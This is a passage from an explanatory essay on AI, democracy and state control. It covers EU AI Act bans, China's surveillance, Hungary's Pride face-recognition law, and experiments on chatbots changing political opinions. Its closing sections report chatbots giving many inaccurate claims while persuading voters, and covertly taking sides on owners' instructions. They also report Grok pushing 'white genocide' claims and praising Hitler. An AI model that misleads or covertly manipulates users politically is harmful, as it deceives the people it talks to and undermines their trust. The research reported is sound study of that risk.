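If nobody can prove damage after the event, it makes sense to have checks that apply earlier, and Smuha finds examples in environmental law. People who breathe polluted air may not know which factory it came from, and some of the people it will harm are not yet born, so legislators stopped relying on people living nearby to sue. EU law requires an impact assessment, on which the public can comment, before projects likely to have significant environmental effects. The European Environment Agency publishes independent information about the state of the environment. Under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty of 1998, people can request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, take part in decisions and challenge those decisions in court.

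Smuha would adapt all of this to AI. A public office that wanted to use AI in its decisions would first assess the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the assessment and invite comments. It would keep records of how the system worked and open it to independent audits. A public agency would study how AI affected interests such as equality over time. Anybody could ask what systems an authority used, including those bought from private suppliers. If the authority had skipped one of these steps, anybody could go to court without having to show personal harm. In the town with the cameras, a resident who had never been on a march could have challenged the police for failing to publish an assessment.

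When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, Smuha welcomed the public regulators it would create but found that it gave the public almost no role. The proposed ban on manipulation required physical or psychological harm, so it would have missed a system that manipulated voters without causing them either kind of harm. The final Act goes somewhat further. People can complain to a national authority if they suspect a breach. The ADAPT Centre (2025), an Irish research centre, also points to Article 27, which requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. This duty falls mainly on public bodies and on private firms that provide public services, and it does not require a separate assessment of the effects on democracy.

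### Do existing rights already protect society?

Lawyers may object that individual rights already do much to protect society. Freedom of assembly exists so that people can act together, and the right to vote is of little use unless others have it too. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, write that surveillance and profiling threaten the privacy on which democratic participation depends, which suggests that a strong right to privacy also protects democracy. Courts have sometimes used individual rights to address very large problems. Smuha cites the Urgenda case, in which the Dutch Supreme Court relied on human rights in 2019 to uphold an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions.

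Smuha agrees that most human rights have a societal side, but points out that cases brought under them usually still require proof of individual harm. The protester in the Moscow underground could complain because the police had arrested him. The 98 people in Granovetter's square were not arrested, so to help them a court would have to extend freedom of assembly to people who never tried to assemble because the crowd was too small. A bold court might do that, but it would then be using an individual right to protect a common interest, and would differ from Smuha mostly in terminology.

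Smuha believes that a society has interests of its own, whereas Pettit is willing to assume that the domination of a group matters only because of what it does to the individuals in it. Legislators don't have to settle this disagreement before they act. Even if the only losses that matter in the threshold example are losses to individuals, a legal system that considers people one at a time will still overlook them.

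### Who speaks for society, and who can sue?

Governments can also use the protection of society as an excuse. A government that bans a march may say it is protecting society from disorder, and a law against societal harm could give it another justification for the ban. Even an honest regulator may not know what to measure. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but also refers to risks to democracy and the rule of law, which are much harder to express in numbers.

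Smuha proposes measuring an abstract interest by dividing it into parts that people can check, as the World Justice Project, a research organisation, does in its index of the rule of law. In the town, researchers could count the marches, the permits refused and the names on the police watchlist, and record how long the police take to answer complaints. No single figure would measure democracy, but if they all got worse after the cameras arrived, the council would have a reason to reconsider. Individual rights are also hard to measure. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes dignity and autonomy as aspects of life that nobody can quantify, and treats rights as political values that people need to reinterpret as society changes.

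The form of the remedy matters more than better measurement, which would not stop a minister from abusing the idea of societal harm. Smuha also acknowledges that EU states sometimes interpret their shared values differently. Letting any resident see the rules for a watchlist places an additional check on the police. But letting the interior ministry forbid whatever it considers harmful to society gives it more power without giving residents anything they can use against it.

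Courts also have good reasons to require a claimant with something at stake, who can supply evidence and has a motive to argue the case well. If anyone could sue over any AI system, well-funded groups or rival companies might hold up useful public services for years. Legislators can relax the requirement without abolishing it. The Aarhus Convention lets states require a sufficient interest in some cases, but treats qualifying environmental groups as having one. This rule is narrower, and probably easier to defend, than Smuha's summary of it as a right for all members of society.

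A regulator can act even if nobody brings a claim, but it may lack money or staff, as some did when enforcing the GDPR. It may also be reluctant to confront the police. Smuha therefore criticizes the 2021 proposal for relying entirely on national authorities, and wants members of the public to be able to act alongside them. A resident could then take the town's police to court over the cameras even if the regulator had decided not to act.

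## How do bans on social scoring and biometric surveillance limit state control?

Residents can more easily challenge police use of cameras in court if the law states plainly what the police may not do. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, does this for a short list of practices. The list began with eight bans, but the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* now counts ten, because an amending law known as the Omnibus added two from December 2026. Six of the original eight limit how a government can control its population. They cover social scoring, predicting crime from personal profiles, collecting facial images in bulk, sorting people by bodily features, reading emotions, and live face recognition by police.

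The Commission's draft of April 2021 contained only two of the six bans, those on social scoring and live face recognition. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal study, the draft's other bans covered subliminal manipulation and taking advantage of vulnerable groups. The study also says that the EU's data protection bodies and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now played an important part in defending fundamental rights while the law was being negotiated.

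### Social scoring, from the draft to the final text

The final Act bans selling, putting into service or using AI systems that rate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to certain kinds of bad treatment. The ban applies when people are treated badly in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or when the bad treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

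Suppose a council uses AI to score its residents on overdue library books, noise complaints and parking fines. If the library stops lending to a woman who never returns books, the penalty relates to the behaviour that was scored and is proportionate to it. The council breaks the ban on social scoring if the housing office moves her down the waiting list because of the books, or if the library bars someone for life over one overdue book.

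The 2021 draft of the social scoring ban applied only to public authorities and those acting on their behalf, and it covered only ratings of people's "trustworthiness". The Council, which represents the member states' governments, extended the ban to private companies in its position of December 2022, and Parliament did the same in June 2023. The final text applies to private actors such as landlords as well as to ministries, in keeping with recital 28. It also drops the word "trustworthiness", so a company cannot avoid the ban simply by saying that it measures risk or loyalty instead.

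The ban on social scoring applies only to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from software that merely carries out rules people have written. The ban would not cover a clerk who deducted points according to a printed table, however unfair the table was.

### What exists in China

China has no single national score for each citizen, although most of Tudorache's listeners probably pictured one when he said in Strasbourg that China does social scoring. Vincent Brussee, then a researcher at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, corrected this misconception in *China's social credit score – untangling myth from reality* (2022). "Social credit" is the Chinese government's name for a loose collection of policies that it announced in a 2014 plan. They are meant to make people and firms keep the law and pay their debts.

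Most of China's social credit system deals with companies. Government departments record a firm's licences, inspections, fines and unpaid taxes, share the records with one another, and put serious offenders on blacklists. A food producer with a bad safety record may then face more inspections or lose the chance to bid for public contracts. European regulators keep many of the same records, but one department usually can't punish a firm for breaking another department's rules.

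Individuals are most likely to encounter the system through the courts. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published a list of people who judges believe can pay a court-ordered debt but haven't. People on the list can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets. By the end of 2018, according to official figures, ticket sellers had turned them away about 17.5 million times for flights and 5.5 million times for trains. The penalty is harsh and applies in a setting unrelated to the debt. But courts put people on the list because of an unpaid judgment, without using a score.

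Local schemes come closest to the feared system. Rongcheng, a city on the east coast, started each resident with 1,000 points, added points for volunteering and deducted them for traffic offences. Dozens of other cities have tried similar schemes. Many are voluntary and offer small rewards such as discounts on public transport, and plenty of residents have never heard of them. In December 2020, the central government told local officials that they needed a legal basis to punish anyone through social credit. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often confuse with the government's system, is a private company's opt-in rating for customers.

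Rongcheng's scheme used little or no artificial intelligence. It relied on a published list of deeds and on local people who reported them, so Article 5 might not apply if a European city copied it faithfully.

China's government controls people it considers a threat with police databases, cameras, censors and prisons, which are much stronger tools than social scoring. Human Rights Watch documented in 2019 that police in Xinjiang used a data platform to pick out Muslims for questioning or detention. That platform resembles predictive policing far more than a credit score.

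### What the ban reaches in Europe

If the system the ban was modelled on is largely a myth, it is hard to know what the ban is for. Judges can't work out what "social scoring" means by comparing a case with a real system, and the wording of the Act gives them only limited help. Almost everything people do around others is "social behaviour", and whether two settings are "unrelated" depends on how broadly one describes them. For example, an unpaid phone bill is unrelated to renting a flat if it is described as a matter of telephone service, but closely related if it is described as a matter of paying on time.

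The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), approved two days after the bans took effect, reply to this objection with examples from European offices and businesses. A welfare agency may not use AI to estimate how likely a family is to be committing fraud from facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as social media posts or a spouse's nationality. Lenders may still rate customers by income and debts, but a credit agency that lowers people's scores for unrelated personal characteristics risks breaking the ban.

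The welfare example resembles a real case in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and used software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many families had to repay sums that ruined them, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The software helped officials exercise a power that poor families could hardly contest, even though nobody in the government had set out to build a surveillance state.

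The ban therefore covers real practices, despite criticism that it targets something that doesn't exist. The criticism that it is vague is harder to answer. The Guidelines don't bind the courts, and a welfare office can usually find some argument that a fact is relevant to fraud. Under one recital, the ban also should not affect lawful evaluations that serve a specific purpose. Until the EU's Court of Justice decides some cases, cautious organisations will probably avoid more than the ban requires, and bolder ones will risk practices that it may prohibit.

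### The Texas ban

Texas also bans social scoring, under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The ban uses much of the European wording, including the two kinds of bad treatment, and adds a third, the infringement of a right under the federal or state constitution or other law.

European legislators began with a ban on social scoring by public authorities and extended it to companies, while Texas narrowed its approach. An earlier Texan bill by the same sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, would have covered private business as well, but the law that passed binds only government bodies. A Texan landlord may therefore score tenants in ways that a Texan city may not, unless another law forbids it. The Texan ban also depends on intent, because it applies to a government body that uses AI with the aim of assigning a social score "or similar categorical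 estimation". An agency whose fraud detection produced much the same effect as a by-product might have a defence in Texas that it would not have in Europe.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas law. Individuals can complain to him but cannot sue under it, and he must give an offender 60 days to fix the violation before suing. A resident scored by a state agency therefore depends on another state official to enforce the law. The rule on face recognition is even weaker, because it applies only when identifying someone would infringe a right they already have. In those cases, government bodies may not use AI to identify a particular person from biometric data or from images gathered online without consent.

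### Predicting crime and reading faces

Article 5 forbids selling or using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or a personality assessment. Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, also lists sole reliance on profiling as a condition of the ban. Police may still use AI to support an officer's judgement that someone was involved in a crime, if that judgement already rests on objective facts about the crime.

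The ban covers predictions of crime based "solely" on a personal profile, so a police force that combined a profile with one relevant fact, such as a recent arrest, could argue that the ban no longer applied. Software that forecasts burglaries by street usually falls outside the ban too, because it makes no prediction about a named person. If most people in the street belong to one minority, the police may still stop the same people they would have stopped using personal profiles.

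The ban on scraping is firmer, with no exception for police. Nobody may use AI to create or expand a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras. The obvious target is Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of pictures from websites and sold searches to police forces. The Dutch data protection authority had already fined it €30.5 million under the GDPR in September 2024. Under the new ban, regulators don't have to argue about whether the company had a legitimate interest in the pictures. The ban covers only faces, so it would not help Ben, whom the police in Viljoen's example detained because of his tattoo.

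Another ban covers AI that uses people's bodily features to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) shortens this list to "certain characteristics", but the specific characteristics matter because governments have used most of them to pick out people for persecution. The ban applies to everyone. Police may still sort images that they hold lawfully, for example by hair colour.

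Police don't always need biometric categorisation software to find out who belongs to a trade union. If they identify the people at a union rally, they have a fairly accurate list of trade unionists. Limits on identifying people in public therefore matter more to a protester than limits on classifying them.

Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other bodily signals, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not, for example, use a camera to check whether a warehouse worker looks committed to her job. Legislators defended the ban as a check on state power, but it does not cover the officials who can detain or deport people. Police may use emotion recognition on a suspect in an interview, and border authorities may use it on an asylum seeker, if they meet the conditions the Act sets for high-risk systems.

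### Live face recognition by police

Legislators fought most over the ban on using real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. It applies to the police and anyone acting for them. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces must comply with the GDPR and the Act's high-risk rules, but this ban does not apply to it. The ban covers only the use of real-time systems, so it does not stop companies from making or selling them.

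The ban on police use of live face recognition has three exceptions, although INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the Act, calls the prohibitions in Article 5 absolute. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in sixteen kinds of crime listed in an annex, from murder and rape to drug trafficking and environmental crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

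A police force must meet several conditions to rely on any of these. Its national parliament must have passed a law allowing the practice, and may allow less than the Act does or nothing at all. The force must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and may look only for specific people. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, officers can start at once and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete what they have collected. They must also report each use to the regulators.

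These restrictions are real checks in Pettit's sense. In the imagined town, a police chief could not lawfully use the live biometric system to identify people at a march, because marching is not on the list of crimes that permit its use.

The exceptions weaken the ban on biometric surveillance because a city can't search a crowd for one murderer without scanning everyone's face. To use the exceptions, the city must install cameras, connect them to a database and train people to run them. All of this stays in place between searches, so only the legal procedure prevents the city from using it to search for protesters.

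The AI Act's restrictions on police use of remote identification, biometric categorisation and individual crime prediction do not fully bind Denmark or Ireland, because both countries negotiated exemptions from EU law on policing long before the Act. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that these restrictions rest on the EU's power over data protection, whereas the other bans rest on its power over the single market.

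### Recordings and national security

The ban on real-time biometric identification does not apply if police film a march on Saturday and search the recording on Monday. Yet a protester who fears a visit from the police has little reason to care whether they identify her during the march or days later. A recording may even be worse for her, because the police can search it again with better software or after a change in the law.

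The Act regulates biometric searches of recordings under its rules for high-risk systems, which take effect later than the bans. Police will need approval from a judge or an administrative authority to search for a particular suspect, but may request it up to 48 hours after they begin. They will not need approval for a first attempt to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. Every search must be linked to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person, so police could not search footage of a peaceful march just to see who was there. But if someone at the march threw a bottle, police would have a crime to investigate and a reason to search the faces in the footage.

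National security is a larger gap. The Commission's 2021 draft excluded only military systems, but governments added defence and national security during the negotiations. Article 2(3) of the final AI Act exempts any AI system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. The Act's bans therefore would not stop an intelligence service from using such a system to scrape faces from the internet, rate citizens by their opinions and scan a square in real time.

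The word "exclusively" sets one limit. If the service lends its system to detectives looking for burglars, the Act applies to the detectives' use of it. The Court of Justice set another limit in 2020, when it ruled in a case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net over telephone and internet records. It held that a government cannot escape EU law simply by saying that a measure serves national security. It also described national security fairly narrowly, as protecting a state's essential functions from dangers such as terrorism. Other law applies as well, including the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the Moscow protester won his case.

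None of these limits closes what Smuha calls the knowledge gap, because an intelligence service never has to tell a protester that it keeps a file on her. The exemption is most useful to governments that treat opposition movements as threats to the state, as governments often have.

### Who enforces the bans?

A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for breaking the high-risk rules. The Act lets each member state decide how far regulators may fine public bodies, so a country can exempt its own police from fines. Regulators could impose the fines only from August 2025, six months after the bans began, and several governments were late in appointing a regulator. No fine was widely reported in the first year of the bans.

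A national regulator is also poorly placed to judge its own government's policies. If a country passes a law that breaks the AI Act, the Commission can open infringement proceedings and eventually take the country to the Court of Justice. Within weeks of the bans taking effect, Hungary passed a law that could justify such proceedings.

### Hungary and the Pride marches

In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament, dominated by Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz, passed three amendments within 24 hours and without public debate. They took effect on 15 April, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*. eucrim's *Hungary* reports that the amendments allowed police to ban a public event if it promoted or depicted homosexuality or gender transition to under-18s. People who went anyway could be fined up to €500. The authorities could also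 use face recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence, which includes jaywalking and attending a banned march.

Budapest Pride, an annual march for the rights of gay and transgender people, was due that June. János Bóka, the minister for EU affairs, insisted that "there is no such thing in Hungary as a Pride ban", according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Rights groups wrote to the Commission to ask for infringement proceedings. They argued that the law allowed real-time identification of protesters in breach of Article 5 and was likely to have a chilling effect on civic freedoms, according to the letter quoted in Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*.

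A Commission spokesperson replied that it depended on whether the police used face recognition in real time or afterwards. If they used it in real time, the case against Hungary was strong, because going to a banned march is not among the sixteen kinds of crime and is punished only by a fine. But if officers took photographs and searched them the following week, Article 5 would not apply, and the Act's rules on recordings were not yet in force in June 2025. The groups would then have had to rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the EU's data protection law for the police.

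The line between real-time and retrospective biometric identification is not always clear. Under the EU AI Act, a system with only a short delay still counts as real-time, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The Commission's Guidelines suggest that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place. Because a Pride march lasts for hours, an officer who sends a marcher's photograph to a laboratory and gets a name an hour later might well be using a real-time system. This may be true even if a human being is involved in every step, though no court has settled the point.

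The march took place on 28 June 2025. Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*, gives an estimate of a quarter of a million people, while Vatai (2026), in *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre”*, cites estimates of more than 300,000, compared with 35,000 the year before. The police did not intervene, and the authorities later dropped proceedings against the organisers.

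The threat of face recognition did not stop this march and may even have helped it, since Zita Hrubi, the spokeswoman for Budapest Pride, told Vatai that opposition to the government had brought out much of the crowd. But a march that the whole country is talking about is a poor test of the chilling effect. People who stay at home aren't counted. People are also safer in a huge crowd in the capital than in a small one elsewhere. Pécs, a city in the south, held its own Pride that autumn. In EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025), published on 16 October, rights groups were still calling on the EU to protect participants from AI surveillance.

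Hungarians then voted Orbán out in April 2026, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. Police allowed that year's Budapest Pride, saying they had found no reason to ban it. Vatai points out that the law had not changed since the previous summer, when police had found a reason to ban the march. Szabolcs Hegyi, of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, warned that the same provision could still give officials a legal basis for harassing marchers in future.

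The law has since changed in part. In the month of Orbán's defeat, the Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 "child protection" law behind the ban violated EU law. Wells's *Hungary votes to scrap anti-LGBTQ+ restrictions introduced under Viktor Orbán* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 parliament removed that law's restrictions on content about homosexuality and gender transition by 139 votes to 51. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026), a Hungarian news report from June, explains that the ban on assemblies works by referring to those restrictions. Their removal has probably left the ban with little legal basis.

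The power to use face recognition does not depend on the LGBTQ restrictions, because it covers all kinds of petty offences. Robson and Wells mention no change to it in their accounts of the October vote, and Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) adds that human rights advocates want parliament to review other discriminatory provisions from the Orbán years. The power may therefore still be in force. If so, Kolaja's worry about inherited cameras also applies to the law, since whoever follows Magyar could use it. In June, Amnesty International Hungary and five other groups asked the government to restore the law as it stood before March 2025, and then to consult the public on how serious an offence must be before the police may use face recognition.

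## What evidence is there that AI strengthens political control?

If Hungary's police can still use face recognition on marchers, it matters whether that power reduces protest. One enormous crowd at Budapest Pride is not enough to show whether it does. The best evidence on surveillance comes from China, where local police have bought face recognition at different times and in different amounts, so researchers can compare places. Chatbots that change people's political opinions might be another means of control, but nearly all experiments on them took place in democracies.

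### Police purchases and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. It compares, area by area, 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The events come from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. The contracts include 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition firms.

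When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police were probably reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy the most face recognition where they expect trouble, so the places with the most of it might have many protests even if the technology prevents some. To address this, the economists used the weather, which the police cannot control. When people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm elsewhere can affect whether people there protest too. The economists estimated how much unrest each area's weather would normally produce, then checked whether it produced less where the police already had more face recognition.

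A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of face recognition cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of face recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks made no clear difference either, so the result probably does not just reflect a well-run local government that likes new technology. But the police did not buy their systems at random, and a force that buys face recognition may also recruit informants or arrest more organisers. The estimate is also imprecise, since in two of the four versions of the main calculation it was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. It applies only to unrest that depends on the weather, and people willing to protest in bad weather may be harder to deter.

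Censors can also remove protests from the record. Beraja and his co-authors argue that Chinese censors had generally left reports of local unrest alone, but that may no longer be true. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) recorded 846 protests in China from April to June 2026, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and attributes much of the difference to tighter censorship. If officials censor most heavily in the cities that buy the most AI, researchers could wrongly credit AI with preventing protests that censors had hidden.

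*AI-tocracy* also follows the firms that sold the technology. Within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products (49 per cent more) than it otherwise would have, including some for commercial customers. The firm also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The economists conclude that China's government and its AI industry can strengthen each other, but they do not claim that the country's political stability depends mainly on AI.

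### How face recognition might prevent protests

A newer paper, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, helps explain why cameras alone achieved so little. It compares the locations of 136,330 protests with those of cameras that software found in 8.2 million street-view pictures. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests. The most heavily watched spots had fewer protests within 200 metres, but some protests may have moved a little further away. The link between face recognition and fewer protests was strongest where cameras were densest.

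The researchers think police use face recognition to find organisers before a protest grows. That would fit Granovetter's threshold model, in which removing one early joiner can stop everyone else from joining. Digital surveillance also gives dictators some of the information about how each citizen feels about the regime that they need to decide efficiently whom to repress and whom to win over with benefits (Xu, 2020). Police seem to want this information. Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, reports that a cybersecurity researcher found an unsecured Chinese dashboard for monitoring foreigners, with a tab for looking up files on journalists.

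Chinese cities still need people to act on the information. They employ "grid workers", who each monitor a block of households and settle disputes, but who may skip patrols and make up their reports. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) is a summary of the sociologist Han Zhang's research on how cities prevent this. Phones track the workers' movements and require live photographs as proof of each patrol. Using 51,611 government contracts, Zhang's team found that protests fell in cities that introduced such monitoring. Much of the monitoring uses ordinary software, although some cities add AI-powered platforms.

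Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, shows how much surveillance work people still do. During fieldwork in Shaanxi Province in 2023, she found that many neighbourhoods scored their surveillance workers out of ten each month and deducted the most points, between two and five, when a complaint turned into collective action. In her statistical analysis, both human and digital surveillance reduced protests, but having more workers made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest, while having more cameras did not. A worker who knows the neighbours can promise to get a drain repaired, or warn someone what will happen if he keeps complaining.

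China's Communist Party built its networks of local watchers long before face recognition existed, and East Germany's secret police operated without powerful computers. AI may make political control cheaper, but a government that lacks such networks cannot replace them simply by buying AI.

### Exports of surveillance technology

Governments are buying surveillance AI from foreign firms. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which firms sold surveillance AI abroad. Chinese firms made 250 of these deals and American firms made 215.

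Established democracies bought more surveillance AI, with an average of 18.2 deals per country against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China, and more than their purchases of other advanced technologies would suggest. They were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. They did not buy more Chinese robots or other advanced products in those years, so a general increase in trade does not explain the pattern.

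Political institutions in the countries that bought face recognition systems tended to deteriorate at the same time. The technology could have helped rulers take more power, but rulers who were already jailing opponents may have bought it as part of that crackdown. A record of a sale also doesn't show whether the buyer ever used the system against the opposition. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that authoritarian governments will see real improvements from Chinese equipment, but won't match China's system without the party organisation behind it.

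### Do people change their behaviour when they feel watched?

The Chinese studies count protests but don't show whether arrests or a chilling effect reduced their number. To detect a chilling effect, researchers have to observe what people do, or at least ask them what they would do.

In a 2016 experiment, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some Americans that the government might monitor their activity online, then asked how willing they would be to comment on or share a Facebook post about air strikes. Among those who thought surveillance was justified, the reminder made people less willing to express an opinion they believed was unpopular. The experiment measured what people said they would do, which people often misjudge. Murray, Fussey and their co-authors interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe about changes they had already made. These interviews are closer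 to evidence of real behaviour, but they depend on people's memories and on who agreed to talk.

Some researchers have directly measured how behaviour changed after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely American intelligence agencies were monitoring the internet. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism dropped at once and then kept declining. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a fall in Google searches for terms that people considered sensitive. These readers had broken no law, and most were presumably just curious. But reading an article is private and easy to put off, and people who care enough to protest may be harder to discourage.

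Making people identifiable doesn't always silence them. In April 2022 the Chinese social media platform Weibo began showing users' locations. According to *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025), this did not stop critics abroad, but it did worsen divisions between regions. Critics abroad may have kept posting because they have less to fear from China's police.

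Surveys of whole populations can also miss the effect of surveillance on the few people who would organise protests. About 46 per cent of the respondents in Guo's survey had no interest in petitions or protests, and many did not think surveillance would ever target them. People who never meant to protest can honestly say that cameras have changed nothing for them, even if the cameras have frightened off those who would have organised a march. Guo also found that support for more surveillance rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale when she showed people a government message about cameras helping to care for children and the elderly.

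None of these studies isolates the effect of AI. The Wikipedia and Google studies concern ordinary internet monitoring, and the face recognition studies do not separate the effect of fear from the effect of arrests.

### Chatbots that change political opinions

A government that could persuade people would have less need to frighten them. Two large studies published in December 2025 tested how well chatbots can persuade people. The first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*), had 76,977 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 political issues in total.

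On average across versions of the experiment, people who talked to a chatbot shifted their opinions by 9.4 points more than people who had no such conversation. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a short message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to provide information were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point to the shift in opinion. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed.

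In the most persuasive settings, however, about 30 per cent of the chatbots' checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The falsehoods were probably not what persuaded people, because telling one model to make up evidence did not make it more convincing. A model seems to get more claims wrong when it produces many of them quickly.

The second study, by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, was about elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of this remained after a month. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opponents of a candidate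 moved by about ten points. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

Most people who warm slightly to a candidate still vote for the other one, so a gain of two or three points on a scale of support does not mean a gain of two or three per cent of the vote. But Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, so a chatbot may well matter in a close election.

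Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* study, which did find that conversation helps, was far larger and better able to detect such an effect. The two studies had broadly similar results on tailoring.

### What the 2026 experiments added

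Governments and campaigns could already hire skilled human persuaders, so the new risk depends partly on whether AI is more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. The humans included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

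The debaters did not catch up even after studying the AI that had beaten them. But when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its advantage disappeared. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

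When the researchers asked 2,782 participants about the same issues five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. One conversation is therefore a weak way to control opinions, but many people talk to a chatbot every day, and no experiment has yet tested the effect of years of slightly slanted conversations.

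Political control also depends on what people do, which their opinions predict poorly. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments, a conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. Chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but got signatures mainly from people who already supported it. A ruling party might therefore gain more by using chatbots to turn out its own voters than by using them to convert its critics. However, signing a petition takes only a minute, and queuing at a polling station takes more effort.

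### Who decides which side a chatbot takes?

Lin and his colleagues made a chatbot support Harris with one voter and Trump with another using only written instructions. A chatbot's owner can give it similar instructions for conversations with millions of users without telling them.

Changes to a company's instructions for its chatbot have already visibly altered the chatbot's political answers. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. That July, after the instructions were changed again so that Grok would not avoid politically incorrect claims, it praised Hitler and xAI apologised. People noticed these cases because the results were so crude. A slight preference for one party's tax policy would be much harder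 to notice.

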